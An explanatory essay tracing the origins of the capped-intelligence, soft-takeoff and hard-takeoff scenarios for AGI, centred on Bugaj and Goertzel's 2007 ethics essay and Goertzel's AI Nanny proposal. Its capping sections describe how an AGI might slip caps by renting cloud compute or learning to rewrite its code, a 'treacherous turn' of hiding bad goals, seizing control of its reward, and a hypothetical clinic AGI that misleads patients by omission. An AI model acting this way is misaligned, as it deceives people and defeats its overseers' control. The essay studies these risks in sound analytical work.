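# Capped intelligence, soft takeoff and hard takeoff: three early scenarios for the rise of artificial general intelligence

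## Where the three scenarios came from

Capped intelligence, soft takeoff and hard takeoff are three scenarios for what happens after people build a machine about as intelligent as themselves. Under capped intelligence, restrictions in the machine's hardware or software keep its intelligence from rising past a chosen level. In a soft takeoff, it becomes more intelligent than its makers, but slowly enough for them to keep interacting with it as it improves. In a hard takeoff, it improves too fast for anyone to correct it. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj and Ben Goertzel presented the three together in 2007 in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*. They wanted to know how to teach ethics to an early thinking machine, and the answer depends a good deal on how long people can still teach it.

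### The ideas behind the scenarios

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was not an AGI because it could only play chess. Goertzel helped spread the term as well as the scenarios. When Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, described AGI as the emerging term for "real" AI, they pointed to a 2007 volume that Goertzel had edited with Cassio Pennachin.

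Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, which is a good deal more than AGI requires. A machine could be a competent chemist, translator and accountant, and so count as an AGI, without being superintelligent. In the late 1990s a few people expected superintelligence fairly soon. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

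In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument for expecting machines to pass from the human level to something far above it. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

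Later writers call the loop in this argument recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and the improved version then makes the next improvement. The intelligence explosion is the rapid rise that the loop is supposed to produce. The two are distinct because the loop could run without an explosion. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the machine's added ability doesn't fully make up for that, the machine keeps getting better, but more and more slowly.

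Yudkowsky once calculated how the feedback loop might speed up, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the calculation on an email list. He assumed that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves computers. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, though it includes infinitely many doublings. Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware, so it was far from obvious that more thinking shortens the doubling time in proportion. Yudkowsky answered that he had offered the sum to illustrate positive feedback, not as a forecast.

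The remaining idea is the Singularity, which in this literature means the transition in which intelligence greater than human appears and change becomes hard for people to follow. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, but he seems to have meant that ordinary technical progress was accelerating. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word its narrower sense. His essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, treated superhuman intelligence as the essential feature. He saw four ways to reach it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might link themselves so closely to machines that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists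 might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

### How "takeoff" entered the discussion

Takeoff here means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *AI Takeoff*, on the discussion site LessWrong, adds to this definition that the machine ends up capable enough to control the fate of civilization. In 1993, Vinge wrote of a "runaway" rather than a takeoff.

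People were debating how fast artificial general intelligence would rise before they settled on a name for it. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) described a partnership of people and networked computers that rewrites its own software, uses up all the computing power on the internet within hours, and then orders machine tools. Yudkowsky (1997) replied that the later stages could take much less than two weeks if a protein synthesis machine were online.

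In May 1998 Clemmensen and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, had a debate that covered most of the later disagreement about hard and soft takeoff. Sandberg (1998) doubted that any single breakthrough would put its inventor far ahead of everyone else. He pointed out that nobody can build a car from scratch, because it takes mining, metalworking, electronics, chemistry and much else, and only an industry of thousands of people holds all that knowledge. He thought superintelligence would be the same. A system that designs better software might improve quickly until its user interface held it back, and then somebody would have to make progress in interface design, a different field with its own experts.

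Clemmensen (1998) named the two positions the next day. In his own, the "spike", one person or a small team sets off the change, and a single superintelligence emerges within weeks. In Sandberg's, the "swell", a large part of the research community takes part, the change is fast only by historical standards, and many superintelligences result. According to Clemmensen, believers in the spike think that one improvement will make its users clever enough to find the next improvement themselves, while believers in the swell think that every improvement runs into some obstacle that other people have to clear. He granted that history favoured the swell, since neither movable type nor the computer had produced a spike. But a spike can happen only once, so its absence from the record is weak evidence against it. Sandberg accepted the summary.

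Both men were talking mainly about people made cleverer by computers, which Vinge called intelligence amplification, and neither used the word takeoff in these messages. The word appeared that September in a discussion Hanson organised. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge wrote replies, and everybody then moved to the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, for two weeks of open debate.

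Vinge's replies already contain both terms. Answering the philosopher Max More, who doubted that everything would change within days or weeks, Vinge wrote that a slow transition, or "soft takeoff", would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one." Elsewhere in the replies he worried about a "hard take-off" in the middle of an arms race. Hanson (1998) quoted from the replies in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* on 7 September, so Vinge must have written them by then. Five days later Yudkowsky (1998) remarked that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". The first use of the terms is unknown. Vinge barely explained them, which suggests either that his readers already knew them or that he thought the metaphor was clear.

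Hanson's complaint in the 7 September message was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would grant that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world if they had a billion years to do it in. Vinge was claiming that the machines would come within decades and the transformation within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted to see the argument. What he got, on 16 September, was a classification. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, offered three headings "for planning purposes":

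- The Singularity does not happen, or nobody can recognise it (he called this "the null").
- There is a hard takeoff.
- There is a soft takeoff.

He added that each could come about in many ways and, though he called it foolish to bet, ranked the outcomes by likelihood. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, but he thought the most likely outcome was a very hard one from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning computing spread across many small connected devices. He ranked no Singularity at all second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with what he called the Metaman scenario, after a book by Gregory Stock. He expected the Metaman scenario to bring "a very 'gentle' take off".

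The runner-up, in which nothing happens, is where Vinge's scheme differs most from the one of 2007. He thought it possible because people might never learn to manage complex software. In his replies to the commentators he had turned this worry into a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's Law being the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips), which says that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Every tenfold gain in hardware then brings the same fixed gain in software, so a millionfold gain in hardware brings only six times the benefit of a tenfold one. Vinge did not assert that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of how effective software is. He would bet on nothing happening if programmers went on specifying every step, and on the Singularity if the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic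 methods that looked more like biology. The neural networks behind today's AI look much more like the second kind, since engineers train them instead of writing them out line by line.

On the day the scheme appeared, Hanson gave up his attempt at a focused debate with the words "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. That is a fair criticism of the 1998 message, in which Vinge did not explain where soft takeoff ends and hard takeoff begins. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) kept the same three options and distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which takes hours.

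### The essay of 2007

Bugaj and Goertzel gave their affiliations as Novamente LLC and the AGI Research Institute, in Washington, DC. Novamente was also the name of the AI system the company was building. In a 2002 essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel had called it his own AI system and cited work on it that he had written with Pennachin and Bugaj. By 2007 the software was called the Novamente Cognition Engine, and the team was using it to teach virtual animals in Second Life, an online world where people move about as animated characters. The animals learned partly by imitation, which matters for Bugaj and Goertzel's essay because people who build a machine that learns by copying have to worry about what they do in front of it.

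The essay appeared in DynaPsych, an online journal on Goertzel's website. One of its references lists a companion paper on the virtual animals as part of "this volume", so Bugaj and Goertzel probably wrote the essay for a printed collection too. They ask which ethical principles people should want early AGIs to follow, and how people should treat those AGIs so that they follow the principles. By early AGIs they mean systems at about the human level that are still learning from people.

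Bugaj and Goertzel begin by rejecting the best-known earlier answer, the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Those laws require robots to obey human orders, which Bugaj and Goertzel call a recipe for slavery. They doubt that a machine with a will and the ability to learn would tolerate this for long. They want rules that bind both humans and machines, so they start from the Golden Rule, which is to treat others as you would have them treat you.

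The Golden Rule has a familiar trouble, which is deciding how literally to take it. Read too literally, it forbids parents to wipe a baby's bottom, since the parents have no wish for the baby to wipe theirs. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on principles that you could will to be universal laws, is more exact, but it makes for poor teaching. Someone who watches you act may have no way to work out which principle you had in mind. On the other hand, if you kept to principles that everyone around you could grasp, you would have to treat a two-year-old, or a dog, only by rules that it understood. Bugaj and Goertzel conclude that no one rule will do, and they propose five goals for people and machines alike:

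1. *Imitability* (their version of the Golden Rule): act so that you would be glad to see others copy you in comparable circumstances.
2. *Comprehensibility*: act so that others can understand the principles behind what you do.
3. *Experiential groundedness*: do not expect an agent to follow a principle unless it has met many examples of that principle in action, in its own life or by watching others.
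4. *The categorical imperative*: act on principles that you would be happy to see as universal laws.
5. *Logical coherence*: keep the principles of an ethical system roughly consistent with one another, so that they mesh and perhaps even grow out of each other.

Nobody can satisfy all five imperatives at once. The authors treat ethics as balancing several objectives, with weights that vary from case to case. Imitability, for instance, counts for less among agents that do not learn by copying. They give no formula for the weights, so a reader who hoped to program the imperatives into a machine will find little to use.

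A simple rule such as "I will not harm humans" soon needs clauses about preventing harm by others, whose side to take in a fight, and the greater good. The paper observes that the perpetrators of every genocide have appealed to the greater good. It argues that people acquire the judgment to handle such cases by living among others who exercise it, and that an AGI would have to do the same. Its teachers would have to visibly keep their own principles in situations that mean something to the machine, give it real moral decisions to make, and reward or reproach it afterwards.

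This is a slow way to teach, and it works only while the machine and its teachers can still understand each other. In the last part of the essay, Bugaj and Goertzel test the method against the three scenarios. With capped intelligence, the method is enough as it stands. In a soft takeoff, the lessons can continue while the machine outgrows its teachers. A hard takeoff ends the lessons, so everything the machine needs has to be in place beforehand. They say there is no way to tell which scenario, "if any", will come about.

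### Two schemes with three parts each

Vinge's scheme and the 2007 scheme both include a hard takeoff and a soft one, but there is no evidence that Bugaj and Goertzel took Vinge's list and changed one entry. Their six references include Kant, two works on mirror neurons and a paper by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, but nothing by Vinge, and they cite nobody for the takeoff terms. They need not have got the terms directly from him, because the words had been in circulation for at least nine years and he had used them at a public conference two years earlier.

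The entries that differ are Vinge's null scenario and the capped scenario. Neither leads to superintelligence, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the version of the null scenario that Vinge thought most likely, people try to build something superhuman and fail because the software is too hard to write. In Bugaj and Goertzel's capped scenario, engineers build an AGI and then deliberately stop it from becoming more intelligent. A forecaster can judge the null scenario by watching how software develops, but the prospects of a cap also depend on who decides to impose it and whether everyone else goes along. Vinge had dismissed deliberate restrictions as hopeless in his 1993 essay. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which human competition would favour. That may be why his 1998 list doesn't include a limit that people choose.

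His list has the advantage of covering every case, since the Singularity must either not happen, happen slowly or happen quickly. The 2007 list leaves out the possibility that nobody ever builds an AGI, which is reasonable in an essay about how to raise one. It also has no separate entry for an AGI that stops improving without being capped. Bugaj and Goertzel would count that as soft takeoff, since they allow that a machine with no set limit may still never become superintelligent.

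Unlike Vinge, Bugaj and Goertzel did not rank their scenarios by likelihood, but they wrote that only an irresponsible team would release an unrestricted AGI without first trying out its ethical training on a capped one. They saw capped intelligence as both a possible future and the first stage of any sensible project.

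## Capped intelligence: machines held near human level

Bugaj and Goertzel would not require a capped AGI to stay at exactly human level. It might be somewhat more intelligent and self-aware than a person, as long as the two remain comparable and the machine cannot set off a Singularity. Their definition concerns a single AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy restated the scenario as a limit on all AGIs in their survey of safety proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). That version is closer to present-day proposals to limit AI capability, but it is much harder to arrange than a limit on one AGI.

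### How a cap would work

Bugaj and Goertzel say little about the hardware and software restrictions that would keep the machine near human level. Their one example is a machine with limited or no ability to rewrite its own code, though other restrictions are easy to think of.

A hardware cap limits the processors and memory an AGI can use. Thinking takes computation, so an AGI that cannot get more hardware cannot think much faster or keep much more in mind at once. The limit is loose because better software can do more with the same chips. It also assumes that the AGI cannot reach other computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that companies such as Amazon and Google rent out computing power by the hour, so an AGI with some money could briefly run on far more hardware than its budget would normally buy. A team that relied on a hardware cap would also have to monitor the AGI's money and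 network connection.

A software cap restricts the AGI's program. Engineers could leave out the ability to self-modify, so that the AGI could still learn a great deal but could not change the program that does the learning. A person studying chemistry is in a similar position, since people cannot yet do much to modify their own brains. Without self-modification, recursive self-improvement never starts, because it requires each improved version to make the next improvement. Engineers could also allow some self-modification, for instance by locking only the most important parts of the code or by approving each change themselves. If the restrictions only slow the machine's rise, however, Bugaj and Goertzel count the result as a soft takeoff.

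Limiting a machine's hardware or code would not directly set its level of intelligence. Engineers would have to impose a limit, see how intelligent the machine turned out to be, and adjust, which would require a way to measure intelligence. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, describe a workshop where a dozen experts looked for tests of progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, doubted that there is any single sensible way to rank minds. A machine might, for example, be at the cap in conversation and far above it in mathematics.

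### Why ordinary teaching might be enough

Capping an AGI is attractive because it leaves people with a problem they already know something about. Bugaj and Goertzel expect the ethics of living with a capped AGI to be much like those of living with other people. Its teachers could raise it by imitation, reward and correction. For example, an AGI working alongside people in a laboratory could see them admit their mistakes and do the same. They could praise it when it reports a failed experiment honestly, and when it hides one, explain what was wrong with that and let it try again. To learn this way, it needs theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and feel) and the ability to learn ethics from rewards, and it develops the rest through experience.

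A capped machine would not need what Bugaj and Goertzel call "ascent-safe" moral imperatives. These are moral rules that engineers would install before start-up and that would have to keep working as the machine became far more intelligent than its makers. Nobody in 2007 knew how to write such rules, so not needing them is a large advantage.

The cap also helps keep the machine teachable. Bugaj and Goertzel think a machine can learn ethical judgment from people only if it perceives the situations they share in roughly the same way they do. A mind that stays near the human level is more likely to do so.

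Rewards also work better under a cap. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine trained by reinforcement tries to maximise its reward in any way it can, so it is safe only while people control the reward. A superintelligence might take over that control, but a machine of roughly human ability would find this much harder. They also report a consensus that external constraints, such as confining an AGI to an isolated computer, may hold less advanced systems for a time but are useless against superintelligent ones. A cap that works therefore keeps the machine at a level where other safeguards work. This may be the best argument for capping, though Bugaj and Goertzel do not make it.

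Their argument depends on the AGI being like a person, but a cap makes it like a person only in its level of intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the values a mind can adopt depend on how the mind is built. Teaching sometimes fails even among humans. They cite research that found therapy for psychopaths ineffective and possibly harmful, since the patients used their improved social skills to manipulate people (they also cite a more optimistic review). A capped AGI with ordinary human intelligence could be as hard to teach as these patients.

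A machine no more intelligent than humans could still be dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that AGIs could copy themselves and coordinate better than people do, and so gain considerable economic and political influence. Other things being equal, a machine that thought twice as fast as any human would outperform people at any intellectual task with a deadline. A team that capped an AGI's intelligence but ran ten thousand copies of it would therefore leave much of the danger unaddressed.

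### The objection to capping

Bugaj and Goertzel raise a more basic objection early in their essay. They call depriving AGIs of freedom one of the worst wrongs people could do to them, and their idea of freedom includes intellectual growth through learning and self-modification. A software cap takes away at least the freedom to self-modify.

Bugaj and Goertzel fear that oppressing a machine that learns by imitation would turn it into something like a malicious teenager rebelling against its parents, but with far more power. They also argue that slavery corrupts slaveholders, and that if machines had minds comparable to ours, many people would sympathize with them and be hurt by their mistreatment.

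Bugaj and Goertzel also doubt that a ban on self-modification would last. Even if engineers give the AGI no means of rewriting its code, it would be about as intelligent as a person, and people can learn to program, so it may eventually discover programming and compilers (which turn written code into something a computer can run). It could then rewrite itself with the same tools its makers used. They add that it would find this easier than people find improving their own bodies, because somebody designed it and the designers may still be alive.

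They tentatively think the only ethical way to prevent self-modification is to write the code so that the AGI has neither the ability nor the desire to modify itself, but they think this is unlikely to be feasible. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that an AGI reluctant to modify itself might come to want to remove that reluctance, or might build a copy of itself that lacks it. They still think such limits could help to control less sophisticated AGIs.

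In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) reject the moral part of the objection, calling it misguided to assign rights to all intelligent machines. If they are right, capping an AGI would not necessarily wrong it, although the AGI might still rebel or learn to program. But they offer little support for capping, because they think it equally misguided to rely on constraining what AIs do. They want engineers to build machines that pursue what humans value instead.

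### Temporary and permanent caps

Bugaj and Goertzel nevertheless want every AGI project to start with a capped machine. They don't discuss the conflict, but most of it disappears if the cap is temporary.

They make this demand in their last paragraph, which is about hard takeoff. Once an unrestricted AGI is running, nobody can tell how much time is left before its intelligence rises sharply. The cap lasts until the AGI's makers give it free access to hardware and to its own code. Until then, the AGI keeps learning and making moral decisions, and its teachers can correct it. Parents who won't let a six-year-old drive are not enslaving her, since they expect her to drive one day and are helping her learn what she needs to do so. Bugaj and Goertzel compare teaching an AGI to teaching a child, so they could defend a temporary cap in the same way. Their worry about compilers also becomes less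 serious, because the restrictions need to last only while the AGI is being taught.

Bugaj and Goertzel give no test for when the lessons are over, and teachers can observe only how the machine behaves while capped. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with the wrong goals might behave well throughout its upbringing and hide those goals better than a human could. Bostrom calls a similar danger the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. In his review, Goertzel answers that there is no reason to think this especially likely, and that researchers could study it in AIs below the human level. Such experiments would be worth doing, but they might not reveal much about a machine that behaves well because it is too weak to gain by behaving badly.

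Training could also fail without any deceit. Sotala and Yampolskiy think values learned from rewards are reliable only in environments where they have been tested. An AGI that can suddenly rewrite itself is in a very different environment from the one where it learned to be good.

A permanent cap avoids the question of when to lift the limits, but it can't be defended the way parents defend limits on a child, because it doesn't end when the AGI matures. If AGIs have the moral standing that Bugaj and Goertzel give them, someone who wants to cap them permanently needs another justification, and the obvious one is self-defence. Bugaj and Goertzel reply that rigid limits are more dangerous, at least for machines that learn by imitation. Whether they are right depends on how an AGI would respond to its limits, and in 2007 their only evidence was analogies with slaves and teenagers. The cap would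 also have to hold indefinitely against a machine that can learn to program, and Bugaj and Goertzel expected it to fail.

### The AI Nanny

Four years later, Goertzel (2011) proposed a much more drastic form of restraint in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagined an AGI that would hold off the Singularity while people worked out how to bring about a good one. It would be more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are more intelligent than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was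 arbitrary.

He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that each advance lets smaller groups do more damage with less money and skill, and that people are getting worse at keeping track of it all. He did not want a permanent ban on new technology, so he settled on a temporary guardian, which he thought would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity. He disliked the idea because he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he compared it to government, which he considers offensive but necessary. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the guardian took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

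Goertzel returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have given up trying to create one. Goertzel presented the AI nanny as one way this could happen, and he now included a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

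The nanny is not a capped AGI in the 2007 sense, because it restrains everybody else, whereas a cap restrains the machine itself. The nanny would also be well above human level, so its makers could not supervise it as teachers supervise a capped AGI. Its own growth is limited more loosely, by a strong inhibition against changing its intelligence *rapidly*, so it could still improve slowly. This inhibition is one of its goals, whereas the simplest kind of software cap leaves the machine without the means to rewrite itself.

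Goertzel had also changed his mind about how far to trust built-in goals. In 2007 he and Bugaj feared that a restricted AGI would turn on its makers, and they thought a very advanced mind would reason its way out of simple moral edicts. In 2011, when critics asked why the nanny would not drop its goals and become a dictator, he told them not to anthropomorphise, saying that power corrupts people because of human psychology. He was now describing a machine built around explicit goals, which may explain part of the change, but it does not explain why the fear of an AGI turning on people was reasonable for the earlier design and anthropomorphic for the nanny.

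Critics questioned whether a nanny would be as easy to build as Goertzel supposed. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of this objection, arguing that a machine that radically rewrites itself has the added problem of keeping its goals intact through every rewrite, which the nanny would not have. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw promise in the proposal but could not tell whether specifying goals for a nanny is any easier than specifying them for an AGI that acts freely.

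In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers argued that a nanny is surely harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence that nobody has made safe. By the time one team finishes a nanny, another will probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI, and the nanny will already be obsolete. This could be true even if Goertzel was right that a nanny is easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Goertzel had written that a working nanny could supervise human inventors as easily as a bright person supervises a room of chimpanzees, but that helps only if the nanny comes first. Chalmers thought an enormous coordinated effort, like a worldwide Manhattan Project, might build the nanny in time, but he doubted that such coordination was feasible. He also warned that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

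Goertzel was still defending the nanny in 2015. He conceded that it would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one that had abolished material scarcity. He had also come to think that something like the nanny might emerge without anyone planning it, as people across the internet adopted AI-powered surveillance for their own reasons.

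## Soft takeoff: a rise slow enough for people to take part

If nobody caps an AGI's intelligence, or the cap fails, people may still have time to teach it. Bugaj and Goertzel call its rise a soft takeoff when it is slow enough to permit "ongoing human interaction". They give no number of years. In 2014 Goertzel added an in-between case, the semihard takeoff, which lasts a few years. Whether a takeoff is soft depends on the people as well as the machine, since ten months might be plenty for a small team that works with the machine every day but far too short for a legislature.

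For people to keep teaching an AGI during its rise, it has to keep learning from them. The word "interaction" is too weak for this argument, because people could chat with an AGI throughout its rise without changing anything about it.

### Controlled and uncontrolled ascent

Bugaj and Goertzel distinguish two kinds of soft takeoff. In a controlled ascent, engineers deliberately limit how fast the machine improves by restricting its hardware or software. In an uncontrolled ascent, nobody takes particular precautions, but the machine improves slowly anyway.

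A controlled ascent may use the same restrictions as a cap, but it limits only how fast the AGI's intelligence rises, not how high. Suppose a laboratory doubles its AGI's computing power once a year, provided the machine passes a review of its conduct. The machine is always under some limit, but each limit can be raised, so it may eventually become superintelligent. The temporary cap that Bugaj and Goertzel want at the start of every project would become a controlled ascent if the engineers lifted it in stages. They don't discuss doing this, though it seems safer than lifting the cap all at once.

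An uncontrolled ascent gives people the same time to teach, but they can't count on having it. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine a takeoff that seems soft for ten years, until a hardware breakthrough makes it hard. No one could be sure that an uncontrolled ascent was soft throughout until it was over.

### What people would do with the time

Bugaj and Goertzel set three tasks for anyone raising a potential superintelligence, whether the takeoff is soft or hard. The first is to persuade the AGI to care about humanity rather than ignore it. The second is to get it to benefit humanity and not destroy it, which is a separate task because a machine could care about people and still do them terrible harm. The third is to persuade it to raise people to a higher level of intelligence instead of leaving them behind.

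Bugaj and Goertzel think the third task, the most ambitious, would require a cure for ageing, a way to upload human minds into computers, or both. Some people might want to remain the individuals they were and others to merge into something larger, so the AGI would have to follow each person's wishes. Bugaj and Goertzel say that where people and AGIs share a mind, neither should be able to force a belief on the other.

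This could help with the first two tasks, though it may seem less necessary than they are. Teachers whose intelligence rose along with the machine's could continue to understand and correct it. But the machine they were supervising would also be the one improving their minds, so they would have to trust it first.

Bugaj and Goertzel think a soft takeoff is less dangerous because the ascent is long and the machine learns in a fairly human way throughout. They don't work through a case, but suppose an AGI works at the front desk of a clinic and learned the job by watching a receptionist. To calm anxious patients, she tells them the doctor will see them in a few minutes, whether or not it is true. The AGI copies her. One afternoon, a patient it promised a ten-minute wait gives up after two hours and complains. The staff check the AGI's records and find dozens of similar promises. They explain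 to the AGI what was wrong, the receptionist changes her own habits, and everyone praises the AGI when it gives honest estimates.

A few months later the AGI is more capable, and it writes letters telling patients their test results. Its teachers remember the waiting times, so they check the letters for the same fault in a new form. Every figure it gives is correct, but it has left out the worrying ones. They had meant to teach it not to mislead people, but it had only learned not to state false numbers. They correct it again, with examples from several kinds of work, and plan another check after its next improvement.

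A slow rise makes the second check possible. In a hard takeoff, the machine would have gone from the front desk to superintelligence still following the narrow rule it learned from the first lesson.

Sotala and Yampolskiy call this approach incremental machine ethics. People solve ethical problems gradually, much as judges build up case law, and don't need a complete theory of ethics and values before they start. The approach also eases the worry that values learned in one environment will fail in another, because a slow ascent divides one large change into many small ones, and the teachers can test the machine after each. The teachers can also match their lessons to the machine's progress. Goertzel and Pitt see little use in explaining the abstract nature of justice to an AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers.

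For this to work, every correction has to leave the machine willing to accept the next one. Bugaj and Goertzel hope to achieve this by persuasion. They argue that a mind that can revise itself will have little reason to experiment with dangerous alternatives if it finds its present ethics convincing. The clinic's staff should therefore explain why it is wrong to mislead patients, as well as reward honest letters. But a con man can understand the argument against fraud and still commit it. Whether an explanation changes what a machine does likewise depends on the values it already has.

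Long contact with people can also teach an AGI bad behaviour. Bugaj and Goertzel note in passing that human guidance has "both positive and negative possibilities", and elsewhere in the essay they name bad human example as one of the most likely causes of misbehaviour in early AGIs. Even if people treat the machine well, it could learn hypocrisy from the gap between what they preach and what they do, and it could pick up their greed and cliquishness. In the clinic, the AGI learned to mislead patients from the example of a kind receptionist who was trying to help.

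A slower rise gives an AGI more lessons of both sorts. Bugaj and Goertzel would choose the teachers carefully and have them explain why other people behave badly. Goertzel and Pitt add that an inconsistent teacher can sometimes be useful. An AGI that notices its teacher breaking a rule can ask why, and if there was a good reason for the exception, it may discover a subtlety it had missed. If there wasn't, the teacher has to be honest enough to admit it.

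### How to slow the rise

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. They admitted that year that nobody could yet judge how realistic the extreme versions of recursive self-improvement were, and they called comparisons with nuclear chain reactions more poetic than scientific. They still wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go fairly slowly, with a great deal of human involvement.

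They would do this by keeping the AGI from improving itself in isolation. Engineers would give it a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. If it wanted to replace its method of planning, for example, it might show them the new method and wait while they tried it out. This would slow its progress but make a sudden turn for the worse less likely. Goertzel and Pitt call it ironic that their proposal is nearly the opposite of "boxing", in which engineers confine an AGI for safety and limit its contact with the world.

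Like the AI nanny, this AGI is restrained by one of its own motives, in this case the wish to consult people, and the restraint lasts only as long as the motive does. An AGI that consulted people faithfully would let them veto any change that weakened this motive, but one that had lost interest in their opinion would not consult them.

Goertzel and Pitt also recommend building advanced AGI sooner rather than later to make a slow takeoff more likely. They argue that the same ideas take longer to develop with worse tools. In ten years' time, faster computers and better programming languages and algorithms would let a team go through the same stages more quickly. If most of the work happens while the tools are still poor, researchers can stop at each advance, study what they have learned, and revise both their ethical theories and their designs. Goertzel and Pitt feared that if serious work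 started late, people with little concern for ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

An early start would make the rise of AGI slower, because an AGI has less room to grow when computers are barely good enough to run it. But it would also bring the first AGI closer, leaving ethical theorists fewer years to prepare. Goertzel and Pitt's advice to start early also weakens each year that computers improve and nobody builds an AGI, because the first AGI will then have more room to grow.

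### Who expected a slow rise

Some writers thought the rise would be slow even if nobody arranged it. Brian Tomasik took this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in 2014. He had earlier leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI that shoots ahead of everyone, but began to change his mind when a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. He also observed that almost all past advances in AI had come in tiny steps, and that companies have good commercial reasons to release a system as soon as it is modestly useful.

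Tomasik therefore expected partly general AIs to upend society many times before anyone finished a fully human-level one. He wrote that imagining such a machine in the world of 2014 is like imagining a Tyrannosaurus rex in a human city. By the time human-level AI arrived, people would have narrower AIs to help them deal with it, such as expert military planning systems that could advise on responding to a rogue AI.

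Tomasik's soft takeoff differs somewhat from the one that Bugaj and Goertzel describe. Instead of a machine with teachers, he pictures many sectors of society adjusting together to many systems. Nobody in particular would be the teacher, and governments and ordinary users would do much of the correcting. Tomasik also concedes that even in a soft takeoff, people would eventually be unable to keep up with how fast AIs think, and would have to hand over power to faster uploaded humans, to AIs they trusted, or to some combination of the two. A slow rise gives people longer to prepare for that, but they still need an AI worth trusting.

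Vinge (2005) listed two better-known forecasters under soft takeoff, Ray Kurzweil for *The Singularity Is Near* and Hans Moravec for *Robot*. He cited both when he said there were many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff. Their timetables are slow, but neither relied on the kind of teaching that Bugaj and Goertzel had in mind.

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his forecasts, Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He put the Singularity at about 2045, which leaves some sixteen years for the rise. He accepted that machines able to improve their own design would do so faster and faster, but he didn't think this would begin as soon as a machine reached human level. He compared the first human-level machines to a hundred people from a shopping mall, who would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence.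 He thought the machines would need time to acquire the skills of trained scientists and engineers.

Kurzweil thought superintelligence could not be controlled at all, so he did not expect people to use the sixteen years to perfect their control over it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he thought the best chance of safety lay in fostering good values in society, because AGIs closely integrated with society would probably reflect those values. He also expected people to merge with their machines. In his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that we will improve our own cognition quickly enough to adapt. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that the earlier book gave detailed defences against the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not against those of AI.

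Vinge suggested trying for a soft takeoff through intelligence amplification. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, but said it could help researchers keep up with it. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge thought this was a fair point. He wanted public research and wide access, so that amplified intelligence would not belong only to secret military projects.

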